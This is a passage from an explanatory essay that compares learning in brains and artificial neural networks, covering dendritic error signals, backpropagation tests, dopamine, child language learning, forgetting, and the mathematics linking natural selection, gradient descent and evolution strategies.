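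A single reward signal broadcast to all neurons cannot have opposite signs in the two groups. It could still train both groups slowly by trial and error, as in reward-modulated plasticity. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Harnett calls learning from dopamine and similar chemicals workable but inefficient, because all synapses get basically one signal. The mice's learning therefore doesn't prove that they had neuron-specific signals, so the team had to look for those signals directly.

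They looked in the apical dendrites, where several theories place the error. A fluorescent indicator of calcium showed activity at two points on each neuron, one near the cell body and one far up the trunk that leads to the apical tuft. The two points nearly always lit up together. For each neuron, the researchers worked out how large a dendritic event usually accompanies a cell-body event of a given size, and took the difference from that:

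dendritic signal = (size of the dendritic event) − (size expected from the cell-body event)

This signal was higher in the plus neurons than in the minus neurons while the error was falling, and lower while the error was rising. The pattern appeared in all six mice and held in neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods. The differences were small, about 0.15 of a standard deviation in each direction. A classifier using the dendritic signals from the last two seconds of a trial could tell successes from failures 57% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

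In a second set of mice, the team used light to activate inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, which quieten the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice did not learn. Their success rate in the second week was 56%, not reliably above chance. However, the light also cut the rate of calcium events near the cell bodies almost fivefold. The team had reset the threshold with the light on, so the quieter neurons could still earn rewards by chance, but such a large loss of activity could impair learning in other ways. The experiment therefore does not show that the missing signals caused the failure to learn.

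The recordings are good evidence that neighbouring neurons receive different signals according to what they do in a task, but weaker evidence for a gradient. All the neurons in a group had the same slope, so the task could test whether the signals had the right sign but not whether their sizes were right for individual neurons. The signals also followed the change in the error, whereas backpropagation's signals depend on the error itself. If the pattern stopped changing while it was still far from the target, backpropagation would send a strong signal, but a signal that tracked only change would be near zero.

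### Teaching signals and corrective commands

The dendritic signals could also have had no role in changing synapses. The pattern moved only when the neurons' activity changed, so extra input to the dendrites of the plus neurons could have been reducing the error at that moment. Francioni and colleagues leave this question open.

A study of another brain region makes the alternative more plausible. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick a left or right spout after different tones. They then moved both spouts to the right, so that the left one blocked the old rightward lick. On right-cued trials, mice aimed right but hit the left spout 42% of the time, up from 6% before the move. After about half of these errors, the mouse immediately tried again toward the correct spout, and after others it gave up. An error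 signal should appear in both cases, but the team found distinct activity in the apical tufts that occurred selectively with the corrective licks.

Apical dendrites also receive signals that look more like a broadcast. Lacefield, Pnevmatikakis and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Recruits Somata and Apical Dendrites*, recorded from the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. Dendrites there responded to rewards whether the mouse had earned them or the experimenters had given them at random. This doesn't contradict the MIT study, because a dendrite could combine a common signal with a neuron-specific one. But a reward response in a dendrite isn't enough to show that the neuron is receiving its own teaching signal.

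A corrective command could also be a teaching signal, as it is in target learning and prospective configuration. Francioni and colleagues note that their results could fit such a method, and that the dendrites seem to carry both a target for the cell body and information about the error.

### Testing target learning against backpropagation

Most approximations of backpropagation require feedback to leave a neuron's activity almost unchanged, while target learning needs feedback strong enough to shift it.

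*Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation* (de Haan, 2024), from a group at ETH Zurich, describes a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. The model predicts that input to the apical dendrites guides changes at the synapses nearer the cell body and also makes the neuron fire more. Recordings from slices of mouse prefrontal cortex confirmed both predictions. The extra firing is hard to reconcile with backpropagation, because an error signal that drives the neuron also changes the signal it sends to other neurons.

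The group then compared the predictions of both theories with recordings from the visual cortex of living mice. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*, presented at the neuroscience conference COSYNE in 2025, reports that target learning matched the recordings more closely, though the abstract doesn't give the size of the difference.

*Credit Assignment in Cortex* (Beumer, 2025), a master's thesis from the same group, explains the recordings and analyses them further. Five mice repeatedly watched one of two images for two seconds, followed by a grey screen for 58 seconds. Each session recorded nearly 7,000 neurons. During the grey periods, activity resembling the response to an image sometimes reappeared spontaneously. If the cortex learns during these reactivations, the approximations of backpropagation require them to closely resemble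 the original response, while target learning requires a different state. Beumer reports that the reactivations shaped later responses to the images and had qualitatively different dynamics, and concludes that learning in this part of the cortex is incompatible with backpropagation.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that learning happens during reactivations. The test would miss any synaptic changes that happened while an image was on the screen. The mice also had no task, so there was no known error for the activity to reduce. The argument that reactivations cause the later changes is based on recordings in which nobody altered the reactivations.

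Even if the assumption is right, the test rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Beumer counts predictive coding as a form of target learning. In the two-weight network, predictive coding changed the middle activity a lot, but its learning step stayed close to steepest descent. A large shift in activity during learning would therefore be evidence against backpropagation as the mechanism, but not against the brain roughly following a gradient. Beumer also accepts that the changes are the same under both theories once a network has nearly finished learning.

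The slice experiment behind O'Reilly's theory seems to point the other way. In the full report, *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026), rising activity left synapses at 1.42 times their original strength and falling activity left them at 0.73 times, while the small changes after steady activity were not reliable. Jang and colleagues call this critical support for backpropagation in the neocortex, but the synapses came from the hippocampus, and the result would fit target learning just as well. If feedback raises a neuron's activity from its usual level to a target, a synapse that strengthens when activity rises will make the change that target learning requires.

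### Looking for gradients in human brain scans

Backpropagation in the brain would also require error signals to move between areas. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for this movement in people in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*. Visual information enters the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1) and continues to areas that respond to more complex features. The early layers of an image model resemble the areas near V1, and deeper layers resemble the later areas. If the brain used something like backpropagation, error signals should then travel from the later areas back toward V1.

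The team used two existing collections of brain recordings. In one, eight people each viewed 10,000 photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to show where activity occurs. In the other, four people viewed 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects magnetic fields outside the head and has much finer timing. The main model was DINOv3, which learns from unlabelled images by training one network to match the output of a slowly changing copy. For each image, the team computed the model's loss and backpropagated it to get the gradients at each of 12 layers. They then fitted a linear formula to predict brain responses from the gradients and tested it on other images.

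The gradients of all eight vision models they tried did predict brain responses. To see whether the gradients added anything to the model's ordinary "forward" activations, the team calculated

gain = (accuracy with activations and gradients) − (accuracy with activations alone)

and gave both versions the same number of features. The gain was above zero. It was largest in the higher visual areas and from 0.5 to 1.7 seconds after an image appeared.

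However, the gradients didn't match brain areas in the order backpropagation would produce. For the forward activations of DINOv3, the further an area was from V1, the deeper the layer that matched it best (a correlation of 0.35). A brain running backpropagation should show the same relationship for the gradients, since each layer's gradient is used to correct that layer. But the correlation was −0.27, so areas near V1 tended to match gradients from deep layers. The timing also didn't fit backpropagation, which computes the deepest layers' gradients first. The forward activations of early layers matched the brain sooner than those of deep layers, as expected, but the gradients of all layers matched best at the same time as the last layer's forward activations.

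A correlation of −0.27 is weak. It accounts for about 7% of the variation between areas and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), so it is better evidence that the expected order is missing than that the brain reverses it. Combining all eight models gave a similar result.

The positive finding is also weaker than it may look, because a gradient can help predict the brain's response even if the brain computes no gradient. A gradient is a complicated function of the image and the model's features, so it can contain information about the image that a linear formula cannot extract from the activations.

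Two features of the design limit what the missing order can show. First, participants looked at pictures, and those in the fMRI scanner also said whether they recognised them, but nobody measured learning, so any learning signals may have been faint. Second, the loss came from the models, and a brain that followed the gradient of a different loss could produce quite different signals. The result is stronger evidence against theories in which errors travel back through the visual areas as a separate wave of activity than against those in which circuits send predictions and errors continuously, as Max and colleagues proposed. It is also weaker evidence against theories that confine errors to dendrites, because neither kind of scan can isolate signals there.

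### Different rules within one neuron

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, found two learning rules inside individual neurons, whereas engineers usually apply a single rule to a whole network. The researchers followed single synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning to press a lever after a tone. Over two weeks of training, one sensor detected chemical input arriving at each synapse while another tracked the activity of the receiving neuron (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*).

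Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours. Synapses on the basal dendrites, near the cell body, tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, which is the classic Hebbian pattern. When the team suppressed firing in some of the neurons, strengthening decreased on the basal dendrites but continued on the apical ones. This is much stronger evidence for two learning rules than the correlations alone.

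Komiyama says in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that the discovery fundamentally changes the understanding of credit assignment. That seems too strong, because neither rule includes an error or a reward. The rules describe which synapses grow, but don't explain how that growth improves the animal's behaviour. Feedback could guide the basal synapses indirectly, by making the neuron fire at the right moments, much as in the ETH group's model. The apical rule is harder to fit with existing theories, because in most theories of dendritic errors the apical dendrites deliver a signal and the learning happens elsewhere.

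Researchers have also found that parts of a neuron learn separately in other brain regions. *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022) reports that after mice learned to fear a sound, the tuft dendrites in their auditory cortex responded more strongly to it, but the basal dendrites did not. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes recordings from the hippocampus of mice exploring virtual environments. When the whole environment changed, the outer dendrites were the first to encode the new reward sites, followed by the cell body. The neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau, who was not involved in the research, cautioned that the dendrites' activity might have come from the surrounding network, because neurons in that region are so densely connected.

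Some of these changes are also very fast. The review *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a rule in the hippocampus by which a single long burst of calcium in the outer dendrites strengthens inputs that were active within seconds before or after it. The mice that Daie and colleagues trained to control a single neuron typically improved within about seven minutes. Gradient descent, by contrast, usually needs a great many examples.

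These findings are hard to reconcile with a brain that applies one backpropagation-like rule everywhere. They don't rule out a gradient in the broad sense used by Shoji and colleagues, since several rules acting together could still steadily lower some loss.

### What dopamine reports

The best-known learning signal in the brain is a broadcast one. On the standard account, the firing of dopamine neurons represents a reward prediction error, which a method called temporal-difference learning computes at each moment:

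error = (reward now) + (reward still expected) − (reward expected a moment ago)

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys behaves much like an error in predicting reward. Suppose a tone leads an animal to expect 0.8 units of juice when it had expected none. The error is +0.8 at the tone, then +0.2 if a full unit arrives or −0.8 if nothing does. In the recordings, the neurons at first fired when juice came unexpectedly. After training they fired at the cue instead, and their firing dropped if the juice failed to come.

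Later experiments have challenged this interpretation. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, gave mice sugar water at random times. A prediction error should shrink a little as the animals come to expect rewards in that setting, but the dopamine response grew. They propose that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and that the animal then looks back for what preceded them. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, argue that dopamine sets how much an animal learns from an experience rather than supplying the error. The classic recordings are still strong evidence that dopamine depends on expectation, but they are less decisive about what the signal does to synapses.

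If the standard account is correct, dopamine is evidence for reinforcement learning in the brain but not for backpropagation. As in three-factor learning, each synapse would also have to keep a record of its recent activity. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* shows how the wiring of a songbird's brain might provide that record. In its simulation, a neuron receives one input that marks the moment in the song and another that carries random variation in the singing. When the second arrives about 15 milliseconds after the first, the synapse that was just active gets a temporary tag, and a later pulse of dopamine can act on it. The model's wiring comes from real tissue, but its dopamine is simulated.

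Dopamine could contribute to the dendritic signals in Harnett's mice. Francioni and colleagues name it as a candidate because earlier work had linked it to learning in similar tasks. If dopamine does contribute, local circuits would have to turn one broadcast signal into opposite signals for neighbouring neurons.

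## Do people and neural networks learn alike?

The recordings do not show which rule changes synapses. Researchers can still compare the behaviour of people and networks by giving both something to learn and measuring how much experience they need, what they forget and how they handle new cases. Similar behaviour would not prove that they share a rule. Differences are also hard to interpret, because a person starts with an evolved brain and years of experience, while a network often starts from random weights.

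### How much language does each learner need?

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three (Frank, 2026, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*). OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on about 8 billion tokens. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) equates that to 730 years of listening at 30,000 words a day. At the same rate, the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 would take about 1.4 million years.

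However, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cautions that people meet language in a rich context, while a language model gets only the text. Models might also be able to learn from much less text than developers give them. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, tests this by limiting models to 100 million words. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12 (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025), so the limit is slightly above the top of that range. In the third competition, many entrants used curriculum learning, which presents the material in a planned order, but new architectures and training objectives worked best (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025).

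Other researchers train models on what particular children heard. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of home videos improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but their performance on meaning and world knowledge improved less than that of models trained on synthetic text. The transcripts cover only part of a child's experience. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) pools 4.67 million words from the same collection of videos, whereas children may hear tens of millions in their early years.

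Children also get more out of each word as they grow older. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old:

log-odds that a child says a word = κ · log(age) + (child's learning efficiency) − (difficulty of the word) + constant

If κ is 1, an hour of speech contributes equally to learning at any age, and if κ is larger, later hours contribute more. For example, if a child has a 50% chance of saying a word at 20 months, the chance at 22 months would be 52% with κ = 1 and 74% with κ = 11. Frank's estimates of κ for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. The corresponding estimates for GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of speech to children clustered around 1.

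These models were trained on roughly as many words as a three-year-old has heard, so a larger amount of training text cannot explain the difference. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and that they use the language they already know to work out new words. Neither explanation requires a different rule for changing connections. The two measurements also differ, since parents reported which words their children said, while Frank measured how well the models predicted words.

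### Learning from a child's camera

Videos from cameras on children's heads restore some of the missing context. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of video from one child. It learned to match many words with objects, and could apply those words to new pictures. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, extended the work to three children and seven times as much data.

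In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Given a word and four pictures, their best model picked the right picture 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But the model's image-processing part had already been trained on 1.7 billion pictures from the internet, and models that learned to see only from the children's videos did far worse. Only about 10% of the video frames came with speech about something visible, and training on those frames alone raised the best model's score to 88.8%.

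A network might need more data than a child because it lacks structure that evolution built into the child's brain, because its data are worse, or because gradient descent is a less efficient learning rule than whatever changes synapses. Most comparisons cannot separate these explanations. For example, the picture-matching experiment identifies vision as a bottleneck, but children's good visual features could come from evolution, experience or both.

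In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them. They kept gradient descent and children's videos but changed what the network had to predict. Their model gets one complete video frame and 10% of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and must fill in the rest. It therefore has to learn to use the complete frame for how things look and the visible patches of the other for how they move.

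After training on 868 hours of children's videos, the model judged which of two points was further away with more than 90% accuracy. It was also competitive at tracking motion with specialised systems, which had learned from labelled examples. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. In a test of what happens when a hand moves objects, the model trained on many children's videos scored nearly 100% in most categories. V-JEPA2, another video model, scored lower when the team trained it on the same kind of data.

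This is good evidence that some of the data gap comes from architecture and objectives, since the gap narrowed without a new update rule. The result also illustrates how evolution could help a learner by supplying ways of learning rather than ready-made knowledge. But no children took the tests; the team assumed that people would score close to perfect. The methods for getting answers from the networks also suited the new model better than its rivals.

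### Learning a second task

When a network learns one task and then another, it often loses much of the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. A network with three weights is enough to show it:

answer to task A = s + a

answer to task B = s + b

Both tasks use the weight s. Suppose all three weights start at 0, the right answer to A is 1 and the right answer to B is −1. Training on A raises s and a equally, to 0.5 each. Training on B must then lower its answer, s + b, from 0.5 to −1, which takes s to −0.25 and b to −0.75. The answer to A, s + a, falls from 1 to 0.25. If training alternates between the tasks in small steps instead, the weights approach s = 0, a = 1 and b = −1, and both answers are right. This is one reason developers usually shuffle their data.

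Researchers have often contrasted catastrophic forgetting in neural networks with human learning. *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022), for example, describes people as free of it when they practise one task at a time. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested this contrast in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* by pairing each of 305 people with a network that received the same trials in the same order.

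The learners had to place six fictional plants on a circular planet, once for summer and once for winter. A fixed rule, such as "winter is 120° clockwise from summer", connected the two positions. They then learned six new plants. For some learners the rule stayed the same, for others it shifted by 30°, and for the rest by 180°. Finally, everyone returned to the original plants without feedback on the winter positions.

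A new rule similar to the old one was easier to learn but interfered more with it. The networks applied the new rule to the old plants after the 30° shift, but easily returned to the old rule after the 180° shift. People showed the same pattern more weakly, in both the original experiment and a replication.

The three-weight example cannot explain this, because its tasks always share the same weight. The networks in the experiment had a hidden layer, and training determined how much of it the tasks shared. After a small shift, the networks reused the old rule's patterns of activity and altered them in the process. After a large shift, they built separate patterns, which took longer but left the old patterns intact. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, which also compared people with a network, likewise found interference when tasks were partly similar.

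People differed a lot from one another. After the 30° shift, 38 of the 80 people in the analysis used the new rule on the old plants. Holton and colleagues call them "lumpers" and the other 42 "splitters". Lumpers were better at working out the winter position of a plant for which they had never received winter feedback (81% against 69%, where guessing gives 50%). Splitters were better at remembering the separate summer positions (67% against 60%) and at recalling in which half of the experiment they had first encountered a plant.

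Networks with small starting weights behaved like lumpers, and those with larger starting weights behaved more like splitters. This match is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than the effect of similarity is, because the team chose the starting weights to reproduce the human groups, and nothing in the brain directly corresponds to those weights. The networks were also small and mostly linear, and the experiment took people about 35 minutes, so it provides little evidence about skills that last for years.

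Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that larger models and pretrained models forget less of what they have learned when they train on something new. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks overlap less. Developers train language models in several stages on very different data, which could hardly work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before (although fine-tuning can still have surprising effects). Lampinen sees a larger gap between people and language models in cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may come to understand the old ones better. Language models do not yet build on earlier tasks as efficiently.

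### A fast memory that trains a slow one

The theory of complementary learning systems proposes that the hippocampus stores individual experiences at once, then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new experiences. This would explain how people can learn quickly without losing what they already know. In the three-weight example, a fast memory could store task A and replay it while the slow weights learned task B. The weights would then end at 0, 1 and −1, with both answers right.

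If the theory is correct, gradient descent resembles the cortex's slow learning, not the hippocampus's fast storage. This division fits the fast rule neuroscientists have found in the hippocampus, where a single burst of calcium can strengthen a cell's inputs. In AI training, the developer's stored and shuffled dataset plays part of the role the theory assigns to the hippocampus. The models Frank and colleagues trained went through their examples several times in random order, which no child does. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) removes this advantage by training a network on a child's video as a single stream, in the order the child experienced it.

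The theory doesn't explain everything about forgetting. Holton and colleagues added replay to some of their networks and, in others, protected the weights that mattered most for the old task. Neither change made the networks behave like the splitters, who avoided interference but generalised poorly. Replay in the brain may need more time than a half-hour experiment allows. The 2022 review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* lists the division of labour between hippocampus and cortex among the field's outstanding questions.

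### Memorising the answers or finding the rule

People and networks can also learn the same shortcuts. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) compared 530 people with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each trial showed a ring of alternating images and numbers, with one more image in the centre. The correct answer was the number three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they got feedback after each answer.

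There were two ways to succeed. A learner could memorise the number that went with each image, which Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield call in-weights learning. Or it could discover the rule and read the answer from the ring, which is in-context learning. They varied how often images repeated:

share of trials with the k-th most common image ∝ 1 / k^α

If α is 0, all images are equally common, while at 4 a single image takes up about 92% of the trials. After training, some tests used new images, which required the rule, and others showed a familiar image with no useful information in the ring, which required memory.

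| Accuracy after training | Varied images (α = 0) | Repetitive images (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| People, new images | 86% | 17% |
| Transformers, new images | about 100% | about 10% |
| People, from memory | 7% | 97% |
| Transformers, from memory | about 10% | nearly 100% |

Guessing gives about 10% accuracy. By the end of training, people in all the groups did about equally well on the training trials, so their scores didn't show which strategy they had learned. When training mixed varied and repetitive trials, 34% of people and about 62% of transformers learned both strategies.

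People and the transformer also applied the rule in similar ways. In a further experiment, people had to move a small window over a blurred display to see the images. Those who had trained on varied images typically found the match, then moved three steps on to the number. The transformer performed the same two operations in reverse order. Its first layer simultaneously linked every number to the image three steps before it, and its second layer found the match.

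This is strong evidence that people and transformers respond alike to repetition in their training, but not that they change their connections in the same way. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also trained two older types of network on the task, and neither learned to use the context effectively. The resemblance therefore depends on the transformer's architecture and not just on training by gradient descent.

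### Blocked and interleaved practice

People and neural networks differed more clearly in how the order of practice affected them. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, had people learn two rules for classifying pictures of trees. Those who practised one rule for a long stretch before the other did better on a later test that mixed the two than those who practised both together. Neural networks did not benefit from practising the rules one at a time.

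Later models reproduced the human pattern by adding mechanisms. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) gave their network a "sluggish" task signal, which carried over from one trial to the next and caused confusion when tasks alternated. They also added a Hebbian step that assigned the tasks to separate patterns of hidden activity. *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* reports a similar advantage for blocked practice in a network that maintained a control signal.

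Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found a related difference between people and transformers. They gave two groups of 50 people the same trials, with the varied images first for one group and the repetitive images first for the other. The group that started with varied images did better on new images and just as well from memory. These people could still memorise after finding the rule, while those who began by memorising had trouble finding it. In either order, transformers learned the strategy that suited the first half of training and then lost it in the second half.

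However, people don't always learn better in blocks. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, build on earlier findings that the better order depends on the task. People learn better from blocks when a simple rule defines the categories, such as "short lines are A and long lines are B", and from mixed examples when the category depends on a combination of length and angle. The paper found that a transformer learning only through weight changes did better with mixed examples in both cases, because blocks made it forget.

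Russin and colleagues then trained a transformer on many small categorisation tasks, until it could learn a new one from examples in its input. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) compares this to a person who has learned a hundred board games and quickly picks up the next. With its weights frozen, the transformer did better on simple rules when the examples came in blocks. When its weights could change as well, both human effects appeared. On a simple rule, in-context learning produced few errors, so the weights hardly changed and there was little to forget. On the harder categories, it produced many errors, the weights changed a lot, and blocked examples caused forgetting.

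A weakness of this explanation is that the network did better with blocked examples because its earlier tasks had also come in blocks. But Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, two older language models not trained this way, also did better with blocked examples on a related task. They had to infer the positions of 16 coloured animals on a grid from nine examples, where colour determined one coordinate and species the other. In an earlier experiment with people, 47 of 58 worked out the system after blocked examples, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed ones. A transformer that learned only through its weights could memorise the nine examples but failed on the new combinations.

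In-context learning reduces how much a network later remembers. When Russin and colleagues prevented a network from attending to some of the earlier examples, it learned more slowly and made more errors, but its weights changed more and it remembered more once the examples were gone. Similarly, people learn more slowly when their working memory is busy but retain more afterwards.

On this evidence, ordinary weight training resembles people's slow, incremental learning more than their quick discovery of rules, for which in-context learning is the better match. Buckman would compare all human learning to in-context learning. Networks can learn in context only after a great deal of weight training. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words were too few for the ability to develop robustly, and they cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared after 2.5 to 5 billion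 tokens. Children infer rules from a few examples after hearing far fewer words than that, so they must acquire the ability more efficiently, draw on experience other than language, or be born with part of it.

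## How close is gradient descent to natural selection mathematically?

Buckman's comparison of training with evolution has some mathematical support. When the members of a population differ only slightly, natural selection moves their average in the same direction that gradient descent would move a single network. But real species rarely meet the conditions for this match.

### From finches to gradients

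In the finch example, long-beaked birds had an advantage s, and their fraction p changed by s · p · (1 − p) / (1 + s · p) in one generation. Count a long beak as 1 and a short beak as 0. Then p · (1 − p) is the variance of the trait, s is the slope of fitness from one type to the other, and 1 + s · p is the average fitness. For small differences, the slope divided by the average is the slope of the logarithm of fitness, so

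change in the population's average ≈ variance · slope of log fitness

The same formula applies to weights. Suppose the weights in a population of two-weight networks vary independently around w1 = 0.2 and w2 = 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 and so a variance of 0.0001. If each network's fitness is exp(−loss), its log fitness is minus the loss. For the usual training example, the slope of the loss is −1.2 for w1 and −0.12 for w2. One generation of selection then raises the average w1 by about 0.00012 and the average w2 by about 0.000012. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001 would take the same step.

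Counting offspring gives the same answer. Suppose half the networks have w1 = 0.19, the other half have w1 = 0.21, and all have w2 = 2. Their losses are 0.1922 and 0.1682, so the half with the lower loss leaves 2.4% more offspring and makes up 50.6% of the next generation. The average w1 rises from 0.2 to 0.20012.

The variance therefore acts as the learning rate. Selection would need roughly a thousand generations to match one step of gradient descent at the earlier rate of 0.1, and new mutations would have to replace the variation that selection uses up. The variance can also differ between weights. If w2 had ten times the variance of w1, both averages would rise by 0.00012, in a direction 39 degrees from steepest descent. In Shoji and colleagues' terms, this is still natural gradient descent, with the population's variation determining the matrix.

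### Mutating a single network

Evolution can also work on one network at a time. A program changes all the weights by small random amounts and then decides whether to keep the change. One common rule keeps every mutation that lowers the loss, and keeps a mutation that raises it with

probability = exp(−β · rise in the loss)

where a larger β makes the rule stricter. Opposite mutations are equally likely, so they would cancel out if the program kept them all. Because it rejects some of the harmful ones, a small average movement downhill remains. For very small mutations it is

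average change in a weight = −½ · β · (variance of the mutations) · slope

In the 1990s, physicists found the same connection between two ways of simulating a particle moving under a force. The equality holds only on average, so the process is gradient descent with a lot of noise. With β = 2 and mutations of standard deviation 0.01, w1 again rises by an average of 0.00012 per mutation, but a typical mutation changes it by about 0.01, which is about 80 times as much.

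### Is the match an equivalence?

Some writers call natural selection mathematically equivalent to stochastic gradient descent. Their proof assumes a fitness function that never changes, a genome that is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers, and tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction. It also assumes each parent has two offspring, one of which survives to become the next parent, and genes from different parents never mix. Under these assumptions, the average successful mutation points exactly along the gradient of fitness. Another version allows a large population that exchanges genes, as long as the whole population eventually mixes and every mutation either spreads to all members or dies out.

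Critics object that gradient descent and natural selection have different kinds of noise. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the choice of training examples and can link the changes in different weights. At w1 = 0.2 and w2 = 2, for instance, every example changes w1 ten times as much as w2, because the two slopes contain the same error and the same input. Random mutations change the two weights independently. Defenders concede that they have not shown the two kinds of noise to be equivalent, but consider this a minor detail. They add that a more realistic model of mutation would also produce linked changes, which geneticists often find.

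The size of the steps differs too. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, whereas the proof only requires fitter offspring to have a better chance of survival. If a program keeps only mutations that lower the loss, and the mutations are very small, the average movement is about 0.4 times their standard deviation, however steep the slope. Defenders of the comparison answer that engineers still regard optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, as gradient methods. This reply is fair for general arguments about local search but weak for predicting a particular network, because the choice of optimiser can affect which solution training reaches.

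A population can also split, which a single network cannot do. Suppose the two-weight networks start scattered around w1 = w2 = 0. The gradient at the centre is zero, but networks whose weights have the same sign do slightly better than the others. Selection separates the population into one group near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1). Almost every network has then learned the right answer, but the average weights are still zero, and a network with those weights would output 0. The proof assumes that the whole population mixes, which rules out such splits. Its defenders agree that the formation of new species is a real difference between natural selection and gradient descent.

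A further criticism is that the result was almost unavoidable. If mutations are tiny and favour no direction, the gradient is the only direction the average can take, and nearly any method of local trial and error would give the same result. "Equivalent" is therefore too strong. The mathematics shows that selection and gradient descent both improve a score by small local steps, but not that they would produce the same network.

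### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies use the link deliberately. A program makes several copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them all. It then changes the original network by

change in the weights = rate · average of (relative score · noise added to the copy)

A copy's relative score is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. The update therefore moves the weights in the direction of noise that scored above average and away from noise that scored below it, without propagating any error backward through the network.

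The simplest version uses raw scores divided by the size of the noise. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give its average as the gradient of a smoothed objective. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) likewise describes the goal as the highest expected reward over the noisy copies, which is not quite the same as the highest reward for the original network. For the two-weight network, smoothing changes the loss to

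smoothed loss = loss + ½ · (variance of the noise) · (w1² + w2²) + constant

The extra term penalises large weights. Starting from weights of 0.2 and 2, gradient descent with very small steps ends near 0.49 and 2.05, while an evolution strategy would keep drifting slowly toward about 1 and 1. Both networks give the correct output, but the same small noise in the weights causes less than half as much loss in the evolution strategy's network. Two methods that adjust the weights directly can therefore reach different networks from the same start and the same training example.

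Random changes to the weights give a poor estimate of the gradient in a large model. For a model with N weights, the squared cosine of the angle between a random change and the gradient is 1/N on average, which is a half for two weights and one in four billion for four billion weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) calculates how much averaging helps. With 30 copies of the four-billion-weight model, at most about eight billionths of the squared length of a step lies along the gradient, so the angle between the two is about 89.995 degrees.

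This should make progress hopeless, and earlier researchers used 10,000 or more copies to train networks of a few million weights. It works with far fewer because most directions hardly affect the score. The weights can wander a long way in those directions without doing much harm, while the small movement along the gradient adds up. If the scores contained no information at all, the distance travelled would follow from

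distance² = rate² · steps · weights / copies

With Hoy and colleagues' settings, this gives 86.8 for 100 steps. Their model had moved 87.3 after learning an arithmetic task, so almost all of its movement was the random walk it would have taken if the scores had been pure chance. They note that other researchers have seen similar random walks in the evolution of an influenza virus.

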